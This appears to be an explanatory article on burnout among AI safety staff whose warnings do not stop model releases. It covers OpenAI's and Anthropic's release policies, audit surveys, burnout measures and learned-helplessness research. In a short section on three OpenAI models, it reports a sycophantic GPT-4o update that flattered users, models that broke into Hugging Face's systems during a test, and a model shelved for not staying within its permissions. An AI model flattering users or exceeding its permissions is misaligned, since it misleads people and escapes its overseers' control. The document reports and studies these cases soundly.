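# Burnout from futility among AI safety staff whose warnings do not stop a release

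## Safety staff, their reports and the decision to release

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ people to test their models for dangers before release. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. These employees report their findings to someone else, usually an executive, who decides whether to release the product. Burnout from futility is the exhaustion and detachment these employees may feel when they come to believe their findings make no difference to that decision.

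AI safety work is a small and fairly new occupation, and there is little direct evidence about the people who do it. Much of the argument therefore relies on research in hospitals, organisational psychology and older engineering cases. More has been published about how AI companies handle safety findings, but most of it is the companies' own policies, which describe how decisions should be made and don't show how any particular decision was made.

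### Who safety staff are

The term "safety staff" covers everyone a company employs to find, measure or report harms from its AI systems. Their daily work varies a good deal.

Frontier-safety researchers study the most capable AI models and the worst things those models might do or help someone do. OpenAI set up such a team, called Preparedness, in October 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), its brief covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models that copy themselves, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two years later the company advertised for a head of preparedness, a job that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described as anticipating harms from the models and guiding how the company reduces them.

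Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave or give up information it should withhold. Trust-and-safety staff do most of their work after release. At OpenAI, platform safety teams do this work. They write the rules for using the products, watch how people use them, act against those who break the rules, and tell colleagues working on the next model what they learn (OpenAI, 2025).

Responsible-AI teams' concerns include unfair treatment of some groups of people and systems whose workings nobody can explain. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 practitioners. They sorted the work into seven occupations: two kinds of researcher (one technical, one concerned with policy and society), data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. The duties in their summary range from testing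 models for fairness to advising on company-wide strategy, but do not include approving or refusing a launch.

Ethics teams at large technology firms go by "Trust and Safety" at one company and "Responsible AI" at another, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). These labels are loose, so a finding from interviews with a fairness team at a company of 100,000 people may not hold for a dozen researchers who test whether a new model can help with bioweapons.

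Outside assessors do some of the same testing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI does not employ these assessors, so they are not safety staff in the sense used here, and a company's indifference presumably affects them differently.

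### From a test to a published report

Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model can discover a flaw in well-defended software and write the code to exploit it. The steps below come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the most detailed public account of what should happen next. This company policy covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

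The finding would come from an evaluation, a set of tasks that shows what a model can do. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model covered by the policy, with warning thresholds set in advance. The testers want an upper estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available. If the automated results leave doubt, human experts can investigate further through red-teaming or laboratory studies.

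The policy has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

The evaluator's result goes into a Capabilities Report. Under the original 2023 arrangement, the Preparedness team wrote such reports. The report goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The company's top leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more study.

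If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well the protection works and how much risk remains. The launch review depends on this document. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It is instructed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". By this point the evaluator's finding is one input to the group's recommendation, and the evaluator may have no further part in the decision.

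At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to put the system into use. That person may accept or reject the group's advice, or decide without the group taking part. The policy states that the group cannot "filibuster". A safety committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The last step is publication. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, with some material cut for security or commercial reasons. It usually does so in a system card, a technical document published alongside the model. Outside researchers, journalists, officials and competitors read these cards. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. An evaluator who does not ask may have to work out from the system card what became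 of a finding. Anyone at the company who suspects a breach of the policy can report it through a separate procedure.

OpenAI has changed these arrangements before and is changing them again. The 2023 version of its safety framework had four risk levels and barred the release of any model still rated above "medium" after safeguards, though leadership already made the decision and the board already had a veto. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that in July 2026 the company moved its safety department under a vice-president for research and safety, and that its chief research officer said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in launches. That statement describes what a manager intends and is not yet evidence of the result. A month later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting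 the framework.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra, the model behind that rewrite, was its first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The finding changed the conditions of the release but did not stop it. Actual influence means how much a report changes what a company releases, when, and with what safeguards. An evaluator who wanted the model held back might still count the episode as a defeat.

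Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work in much the same way, with some differences that may affect how its staff see their position. This account follows version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in April 2026; Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July. Its specialists assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually outsiders too, comment on weak methods and gaps in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. At least one person with a safety role therefore shares in the decision.

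The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board, hear of the outcome afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the danger anyway. In a late April revision, Anthropic (2026) also allowed the Trust to request an outside review.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, whereas a Risk Report appears every three to six months, covers all the models in public use at the time, and has to explain whether their benefits justify their risks. Most staff can read the unredacted text. But Anthropic's policy does not require that the risk be low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can use the reports to state that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high while still deciding to proceed. Safety staff could therefore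 write an accurate and alarming report, have the right people read it, and still see the release go ahead without anyone breaking a rule.

At many other companies the process is less formal. For the study that Stanford HAI summarised, Sanna Ali and her colleagues interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. In some firms, the product team fills in an impact assessment early on and the ethics team reads it. If the product involves something like bail or sentencing, the two teams study the likely harm together. In others, product teams don't have to consult anyone. Ethics staff may come in shortly before launch, ask for a delay, and be refused by the manager in charge, whom they cannot overrule.

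### What burnout means

In ordinary speech "burnout" can mean anything from a bad month to a breakdown. The usual reference point is the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases, or ICD-11, which the World Health Organization maintains so that countries can record health problems in the same terms. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) gives the wording. The classification treats burnout as a syndrome that comes from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed", and gives it three dimensions:

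- "feelings of energy depletion or exhaustion";
- "increased mental distance from one's job", or negative or cynical feelings about it;
- "reduced professional efficacy", a sense of doing the job less well or to less effect.

Questionnaires can score the three separately, so a person may be cynical without being tired.

The WHO classes burnout as a factor that leads people to seek health care, not as a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. The American Medical Association (AMA) advises ruling out adjustment disorder, anxiety and mood disorders before using the label, and nobody can rule these out from a resignation letter or a social media post.

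The definition does not limit the source of the stress. Overwork, meaning more work or longer hours than a person can recover from, is the most obvious source, and people who test models against a launch date may well be overworked. But someone who works reasonable hours could also meet the definition. One possible source of their stress is perceived futility, the belief that reporting will make no difference, whether or not that belief is true.

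Writers use the phrase "organisational burnout" in two ways. Here it means burnout in individual people caused by how their organisation works, including who gets consulted, who can say no and what happens to a report. Some authors instead use it for a whole organisation that is worn out, with stalled projects and staff who no longer expect anything to improve. A company could have burnt-out safety staff while morale was high elsewhere, which is plausible in a booming industry.

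### The claim in six premises

The claim that futility burns out safety staff, and that the public is less safe for it, is really a chain of claims.

1. Companies charge safety staff with seeing and reporting serious risks.
2. Many of their reports do not change the release.
3. Safety staff come to expect this.
4. The expectation causes a strain distinct from overwork.
5. The strain makes people leave or fall silent.
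6. Safety work gets worse as a result.

Each premise can be false while the others are true, as the second and third show. An evaluator who never hears that their finding delayed a launch by two weeks may conclude that reporting is useless, even though the report had an effect. A red-teamer, on the other hand, may see ten reports change nothing and still expect the eleventh to be different, or may never have thought that stopping releases was the job.

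The fourth premise could fail even if the first three held, because safety staff might be exhausted around a launch from long hours, which have little to do with how leadership treats their report. The fifth could fail because people under strain sometimes stay and keep objecting, whether because of their colleagues, their pay or stubbornness. Departures need not damage the work if capable replacements arrive or if those who left do more good outside. Safety work might also decline for reasons unrelated to burnout, such as too few testers or too little time before a launch.

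The premises also require different kinds of evidence. Company documents can largely settle the first. Testing the second requires knowing what a release would have looked like without the report, which outsiders seldom know. The third and fourth concern what people believe and feel, so testing them requires surveys and interviews. The fourth also requires a way to separate the effect of futility from the effect of long hours. The fifth requires records of who left and who stopped raising concerns, along with their own accounts of why. The sixth requires a measure of the quality of the safety work before and after.

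## When a report is futile

A report is futile if the company would have released the same system, on the same date and with the same safeguards, had nobody filed it. Perceived futility is the belief that future reports will be futile.

Whether managers accept a recommendation is a poor guide to its influence. If an evaluator asks for a filter that the product team had already decided to build, the team will agree, but the request will have changed nothing. A report can also change a release even when its recommendation is rejected. For example, an executive might refuse a tester's request for a month's delay but find the report worrying enough to order another week of testing.

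Reviewers can also influence a product before anyone writes a report. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, between February and July 2023. At the companies with the most settled procedures, product teams knew that an ethics review was coming and had to think about possible harms in advance. If a team removes a problem at that stage, the reviewer may never learn that it existed. But some interviewees limited their requests to what they thought a product team would accept, so counting accepted recommendations would overstate their influence.

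### Refusals, errors and late changes

Reporting is not futile just because an executive overrules a safety employee once. The executive may have had reasons specific to that launch, in which case the refusal is weak evidence of how they would respond to a warning about the next one.

The report may also be wrong. If a tester predicts a harm that was never going to happen, the report should not have changed the company's decision. A release against advice therefore does not by itself show that the advice was right. Later events may not show whether it was right either, because even when a tester correctly puts the chance of serious misuse at one in ten, there will be no serious misuse nine times out of ten. A manager can also believe the whole report and still judge that the product's benefits outweigh the danger.

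Companies often act on part of a report. One applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about a generative AI product whose ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team saw that function as a selling point and kept it, but accepted the stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. Other interviewees agreed with product teams to spread their fixes over several releases. They still influenced the product this way, but the later fixes did not help people harmed by earlier releases.

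### How often recommendations fail

The nearest thing to a failure rate comes from a survey of people who audit AI systems, which involves checking a system against set criteria and recommending changes. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) collected 152 responses in September and October 2021, including 56 from people who had taken part in an audit. It found that 80 per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation responsible for the system did not make.

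That figure is the share of auditors who have ever had a recommendation fail, not the share of recommendations that fail. An auditor who had one recommendation out of fifty fail counts the same as an auditor who had all fifty fail, and in most advisory jobs a few refusals over a career would be normal. The paper does not give the number of people who answered this question.

The same survey has better evidence on the power auditors lack. Of the 43 respondents who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 (65 per cent) said they had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53 per cent) said they could not require specific changes before the system went into use.

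These results carry over to safety staff only in part. Only 12 of the auditors worked inside the company they audited, while others were contractors or independent researchers. Of the 152 responses, 95 came from a public appeal on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, so people with a grievance may have been more eager to reply. The survey also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared.

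Calculating the true success rate would require a company's own log of every recommendation and its outcome. Even that rate could mislead, because it would give every recommendation equal weight. A team that had ten wording changes accepted but was overruled on whether to launch would have a success rate of 91 per cent.

### Why product teams turn recommendations down

Interviews can't supply a rate either, but they show more fully how a recommendation fails. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which Stanford HAI summarised, draws on 25 interviews. Four were with people from outside responsible AI, to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, so the people with the most to tell may be missing.

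Most of the ethics staff found product teams friendly, but ran into trouble when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company (all names are pseudonyms), recalled no hostility, only teams that would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Company leaders set the dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the money and staff time needed for a fix. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after training the model, when changing direction was most expensive. In several cases the interviewees thought the feature should not use AI at all, which was hard to propose a few weeks before launch.

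Performance metrics also worked against them. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the platform's harms would cost the company more than measures to slow users down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and because the burden of proof was on the person asking for caution, the company kept favouring engagement. Even engineers who wanted to help had a similar problem. When ethics staff gave them tools for measuring fairness, they asked whether they had to score 80 or 85 per cent, and often nobody could tell them.

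Reorganisations undid work that had already succeeded. James had three bosses in three months. Staff with no formal authority depend on knowing whom to persuade, and a reshuffle can remove the manager who had agreed to act. It also removes people who remember what the company has already tried. Ali and colleagues got replies from six product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that some recommendations fail because nobody asks for them.

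In the later study, Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had considerable control over finding and measuring problems but much less over fixing them. A fix may take time or remove a feature, while measuring a problem seldom disrupts anyone's work. One interviewee's team had built a fairness measure into its company's system for comparing product versions. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," the interviewee said.

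A legal requirement was the most reliable way round this. Executives dropped their objections if a company lawyer said that regulation required a change. A public scandal also gave ethics staff more power for a while, and some of them got results by presenting a harm as a product defect. Other concerns did badly. One product manager said that where fairness would hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

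Both studies mainly concern ethics work, such as fairness, at established technology firms, and both predate the current release policies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under those policies, a finding that crosses a written threshold triggers specific duties, much as a legal requirement did for the ethics staff. Staff who raise a concern that no threshold covers have to rely on persuasion.

Persuasion can be risky for the person doing it. Companies judged employees by their contribution to launches and business metrics, so someone who objected could lose out on a promotion. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, told Ali and colleagues why he left. He expected that he would spot a problem shortly before or after a launch and then have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He also objected to the pressure on people who "are often not senior enough to be making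 those decisions" but must tell a team to cancel its product. Dave's complaint was about the personal risk, and he did not say that the company ignored his reports. Someone could have the same complaint at a company that acted on every warning.

### Decoupling

A company can have an ethics policy, team and review that have little effect on its products. Sociologists call this decoupling. Ali and colleagues took the idea from John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while the daily work goes on much as before. A school's head, for example, may announce a new way of teaching but seldom visit classrooms to see whether anyone uses it.

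The term covers two different gaps. The first is between policy and practice, as when a company promises to test every product for bias but its teams skip the test. The second is between practice and results, as when the teams run the test, write it up and send it to the right people, but the company launches what it would have launched anyway. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that the gap between practice and results had become more common because outsiders now watch whether companies do what they promise. Ignoring a published policy looks like a moral failure, so companies carry it out. If the results are hard to measure, as they are in AI ethics, it is difficult to show that the policy achieves little.

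This may confuse the employee more, since every colleague has followed the policy and there is nobody to blame. One scientist whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed worked at a company with clear ethics guidelines and a defined release procedure. When the scientist's team joined a major launch, it was told that it had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

A single release despite an alarming report does not establish that release decisions are decoupled from test results, because executives who read the report, weighed the risk and accepted it may have done what the policy intended. A series of launches that looked the same whatever the tests had found would be stronger evidence.

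### Three OpenAI models

Not all of OpenAI's launches since 2025 fit that description. The company has published its own account of two, and they turned out differently.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing before the launch. Experienced model designers had spent time talking to the new version, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the pre-launch tests measured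 it.

The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but decided to launch. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), on his technology blog, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated results over the testers.

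By OpenAI's account, the testers' doubts did not change what it released that week, though they may have had some influence later. The company promised to treat behaviour of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. But the promise followed an embarrassing public failure, which probably did more to bring it about than the original doubts. A tester could reasonably remember the episode as proof that nobody listens, or as vindication within a week. The case was also picked in hindsight, so judging how reliable such hunches are would require counting the updates that felt wrong to testers and turned out fine.

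GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was a different case because tests found a specific danger for which OpenAI already had a written threshold. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks and trained it to refuse more requests for help with hacking. On tests designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

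It is hard to tell how much of the delay and the added safeguards the evaluators caused. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributed the slower release to OpenAI's judgement that Astra could reach the Critical threshold. But in July other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in response. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it occurred, and that it added monitoring of its agents partly for that reason. A real break-in probably influences executives more than a test score does, and OpenAI's executives saw both within a few weeks.

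A third case went further. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. If the report is accurate, test results stopped a launch, though OpenAI could still release the model later. Unlike the accounts of the other two models, this one comes from the press and not from the company.

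Three cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs. The public hears about a warning mostly when the company publishes it or something goes wrong. Outsiders may never know there was a warning if an executive overrules the tester and no harm follows, or if a team quietly fixes the problem the same week.

### How useful work can feel futile

Even where reports have influence, the people who write them may not see it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each report has a 5 per cent chance of changing a release, independently of the others. About 60 per cent of people who file ten reports would then see no effect (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), as would about 36 per cent of those who file twenty. If a team of 20 people filed ten reports each, about ten of the 200 reports would change a release on average, but about 12 of the 20 people would see no effect from their own reports. If the ten successes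 prevented serious harm, the team would have been well worth its cost.

An employee in this position cannot easily tell bad luck from a hopeless job. Suppose an employee starts out thinking it equally likely that reports have this 5 per cent chance and that they have no chance at all. After ten failures, the probability that reporting is hopeless should rise from 50 per cent to about 63 per cent, and after twenty to about 74 per cent. It would take 58 failures in a row to reach 95 per cent, and most people would give up hope long before then.

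Poor feedback makes reporting seem even more futile. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed knew little about how product teams had weighed their findings. In the invented team, if employees heard about only half of the changes they caused, the share who saw no effect from ten reports would rise from 60 to about 78 per cent.

However, it is optimistic to assume that reports are independent, because reports to the same manager tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose one product team in twenty always acts on reports and the other nineteen never do. The average is still 5 per cent, but a tester assigned to one of the nineteen could file reports for years without effect and would be right to expect nothing. The interviews fit this pattern better than they fit independence. Staff told Ali and colleagues that they worked closely with product teams who cared and sometimes gave up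 entirely on teams who were indifferent. Some of them were probably right to be pessimistic about a particular team.

There is less evidence about what staff expect than about what happens to their recommendations. In the auditor survey, 89 per cent agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. That belief is close to perceived futility, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked about companies in general, and many respondents had never audited anything. The staff who trimmed their requests before making them are better evidence, because they acted on what they expected. They thought only some requests were hopeless and kept making others.

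Some people who expect to lose an argument still think the work is worthwhile. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed believed their main contribution was to give product teams a sound analysis, and that they lacked the background to make the final decision. The scientist whose team had heard that its findings would not matter was one of them. The scientist was frustrated to see product teams compromise on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should have the last word, saying "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done".

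## How futility differs from overwork

If perceived futility causes its own kind of strain, that strain should have different workplace causes, symptoms and remedies from the strain caused by long hours. Psychologists have looked for such differences mainly among nurses and doctors, and their experiments on ineffective effort used students, dogs and rats. This research can show how futility might wear a person down, but not how many AI safety staff it affects.

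### How researchers measure burnout

Most studies use the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. People read statements about their work and mark how often they feel that way, from never (0) to every day (6). Researchers turn the answers into three scores, for exhaustion, cynicism and effectiveness ("professional efficacy"). The publisher's page, Mind Garden's *Maslach Burnout Inventory™ (MBI)*, lists a 22-item version for health and social care staff and a 16-item General Survey for people in any job.

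The General Survey would suit safety staff best. The original questionnaire measured how coldly staff had come to treat their patients or clients. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) explains that the questionnaire's designers later broadened this to detachment from the work itself and renamed it cynicism.

The General Survey counts doubt about the significance of one's work towards cynicism. The student form includes the statement "I doubt the significance of my studies", and the form for workers has a matching statement about work. A tester who has concluded that reports change nothing would probably agree with the workers' statement, so part of any correlation between perceived futility and cynicism comes from the wording of the questions.

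The efficacy score has the opposite problem. Maslach and Leiter describe efficacy as people's judgement of the value of their work and the quality of their contribution, but *Subtypes in clinical burnout patients enrolled in an employee rehabilitation program* describes its loss as a feeling of incompetence. A tester who is sure that the tests were excellent and that nobody heeded them could therefore still get a respectable efficacy score. A survey of safety staff would need separate questions about competence and influence.

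These scales also have no natural point at which burnout begins. *Burnout, resilience, and cardiometabolic phenotype in an academic medical faculty* covers 106 medical academics in the United Arab Emirates. Of these, 61 per cent had a bad score on at least one dimension, but only 4 per cent did on all three. The researchers set the cut-offs relative to the group's own average, and they counted anyone below a point slightly above that average as low on accomplishment. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 54 per cent of any group would fall below that point, however happy its members were.

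### Six areas of working life

Maslach and Leiter sort the causes of burnout into six areas in which a job can suit a person badly:

- workload: more work than the person can do and recover from;
- control: too little influence over decisions that affect the work, or too few resources to do it well;
- reward: too little pay, recognition or satisfaction;
- community: unsupportive colleagues and unresolved conflicts;
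- fairness: decisions that seem unjust, or a lack of respect in how managers reach them;
- values: a gap between what the person thinks the work is for and what the employer wants from it.

Overwork falls under the area of workload, but futility has no area of its own. An evaluator whose report changes nothing may lack control over the release, or may feel unrecognized because nobody replied. They may think that the executive never read the report fairly, or that the company cares more about the launch date than about the danger. These complaints can occur separately. An evaluator who is completely free to choose how to test a model but has no influence on its release might even report plenty of control.

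*Exploring rural Scottish GPs’ migration decisions* reports that earlier research consistently links workload to burnout through exhaustion.

The results for control are less consistent. *Burnout in nursing*, a review, covers seven studies of control. In two, nurses with little control did worse on all three dimensions of burnout, and in two others control made no difference. A fifth study linked low control to exhaustion only among day-shift nurses, and a sixth linked exhaustion to control over the practice setting.

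In the remaining study, Leiter and Maslach traced a longer path from control to burnout. Nurses' control over their work predicted how they rated fairness, reward and community. Fairness predicted whether they felt they shared their employer's values, and values predicted all three dimensions of burnout. Reward also predicted cynicism. If this path is right, much of the effect of a lack of influence on burnout is indirect. A nurse with no say comes to see decisions as unfair, and then to doubt that she and the hospital share the same values. A safety evaluator could plausibly react the same way after a few unexplained refusals.

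Nurses whose values clashed with their job were more exhausted as well as more cynical, so workload may not be the only cause of exhaustion. Exhaustion is therefore a poor guide to its cause. Cynicism or low effectiveness in someone who is not especially tired is better evidence that something other than the hours is wrong.

Feeling ineffective seems to depend heavily on how other people respond. Maslach and Leiter associate it with a lack of recognition. They report that among psychiatrists, demanding patients and families were associated with exhaustion and coldness, while poor relations with superiors and colleagues were associated with a low sense of accomplishment. Their explanation is that people learn mainly from colleagues whether they are doing their job well. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed got little such feedback.

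Most of this research is correlational, and Maslach and Leiter acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested its causal assumptions directly. The causation could also run the other way. Burnout may lead a nurse to judge a ward more harshly, and cynicism may lead a tester to give up on an executive who would have listened.

### Overextended, disengaged and ineffective workers

In *Latent burnout profiles* (2016), Leiter and Maslach looked for groups of people with similar combinations of the three scores. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that treats a sample as a mixture of hidden groups. It estimates each group's typical scores and how likely each person is to belong to it. Their data came from two large samples of health care workers, and they found five profiles. The study of medical academics in the Emirates sorted its 106 participants into the same five:

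| Profile | Pattern of scores | Share of the medical academics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | good on all three dimensions | 38.7% |
| Ineffective | poor on effectiveness only | 34.0% |
| Burnt out | poor on all three | 17.9% |
| Overextended | high on exhaustion only | 8.5% |
| Disengaged | high on cynicism only | 0.9% |

*Analyzing Latent Burnout Profiles* (Aguayo-Estremera, Membrive-Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) reports that engaged workers were also the largest group in Leiter and Maslach's own data, followed by ineffective workers. Leiter and Maslach found that disengaged workers had a worse experience of their workplace than overextended workers did, and that their experience was closer to that of burnt-out workers. They concluded that exhaustion alone is a poor measure of burnout.

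The profiles describe people's scores and not what caused them, so they don't justify matching overwork with the overextended profile and futility with the other two partial profiles. A worker may be disengaged because of a bullying manager or a dull job, without ever having had a report ignored.

The five profiles have not replicated well either. Aguayo-Estremera and colleagues say that most later studies of workers failed to reproduce them and usually found four groups. A study of young researchers found all five, but a four-group solution also fitted its data well. In Aguayo-Estremera and colleagues' own sample of 1,162 Spanish students, different statistical tests supported different numbers of groups. They chose five, but the disengaged and ineffective groups only loosely resembled the original profiles.

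*Characterizing potential subtypes and influencing factors of burnout in emergency department nurses* divides 1,540 nurses into three groups. The largest group, at 41 per cent, had little exhaustion or coldness towards patients but a low sense of effectiveness. About 27 per cent did badly on all three dimensions, and 32 per cent did well on all three.

Workers who are cynical but not tired are hard to find. There was one among the 106 medical academics, and no such group among the emergency nurses. In both studies, people who felt ineffective without being tired or cynical were common. This suggests that people can feel they achieve little without being overworked, but that they are usually exhausted by the time that feeling has turned into cynicism.

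### Learned helplessness

One explanation of how futility could wear people down comes from animal experiments in the 1960s. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group received electric shocks in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the escape group, but its panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks.

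A day later the researchers put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned this easily, as did those that had received none. Six of the eight that had been unable to stop them never escaped. Since the two shocked groups had received identical shocks, the difference had to come from whether the dogs could stop them. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shocks over several years, about two thirds became helpless and the rest behaved normally.

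Their definition of control compares two probabilities, the chance of an outcome if the animal acts and the chance if it does not. If the two are equal for everything that the animal can do, it has no control. A futile report fits the same definition:

P(change to the release | report) = P(change to the release | no report)

The comparison matters because launches can be delayed for reasons unrelated to a tester's reports. If half of a company's launches are delayed regardless of these reports, a tester who sees five launches delayed after ten reports may have had no influence on any of them.

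Maier and Seligman argued that the animals had learned that their actions made no difference and expected this to continue. They reported similar effects in people. They described a college student who solved scrambled-word puzzles quickly once he noticed that the letters always followed the same pattern. Another student, who had first faced unsolvable problems or inescapable noise, failed the first two puzzles, solved the third and then failed eight in a row. He then solved six in a row and spotted the pattern, so his helplessness ended within the session.

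Decades later, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their theory, writing in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* that the original "got it backwards". In their revised account, passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, and animals instead learn that they have control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reports that shock makes rats passive and fearful by activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. If a rat can end the shock by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and quietens those cells.

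Researchers tested the account by interfering with the prefrontal area. When they switched it off, rats still learned to turn the wheel and stop the shocks, but later behaved as if they had been helpless. Rats that could not stop the shocks later escaped normally if researchers had stimulated the area. Having had control also protected male rats against later inescapable shocks, in one experiment for 56 days.

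On the original theory, ten ignored reports could be enough to make a tester give up, because the tester learns from each one that reporting is useless. On the revised theory, prolonged stress makes people passive unless they can see that something they do has an effect. That would make overwork and futility less separate than the fourth premise implies, since long hours cause stress and visible influence would protect the tester from it. A tester with reasonable hours and no influence lacks that protection but is also under less stress. The theory could still apply to that tester if the releases are stressful in themselves, for example because the tester believes that each one puts people in danger.

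It may also matter whether testers find out that they succeeded. The rats whose prefrontal area was switched off had control over the shocks but did not benefit from it. By analogy, a tester who delayed a launch by a week and never heard about it would be no better protected than one who had failed to delay it.

That analogy is loose. A rat turning a wheel stops its own pain, whereas an evaluator tries to change what a company does to other people. Inescapable shock made animals passive for only two or three days, which is weak evidence about the effects of a job held for years. Baratta and colleagues also report that control did not protect female rats, and they do not know whether people show a similar sex difference.

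### Unread and dismantled work

A second explanation is that people put less into work when they cannot see its point. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested this in *Man's search for meaning* with two experiments on students. They kept the task and the pay the same and changed only what happened to the finished work.

In the first, 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched sheets of random letters for ten places where the letter "s" appeared twice in a row. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each one after that, and could stop at any time. Some wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. For others, the experimenter put each sheet on a tall pile without looking at it, and for the rest, fed it straight into a shredder.

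Students whose sheets the experimenter looked at completed 9.0 sheets on average, compared with 6.8 for those whose sheets went on the pile and 6.3 for those who watched theirs being shredded. Almost half of the first group kept working until the pay reached zero. The difference between the other two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Being ignored was about as discouraging as seeing the work destroyed, even though the students whose sheets were shredded could have cheated most easily.

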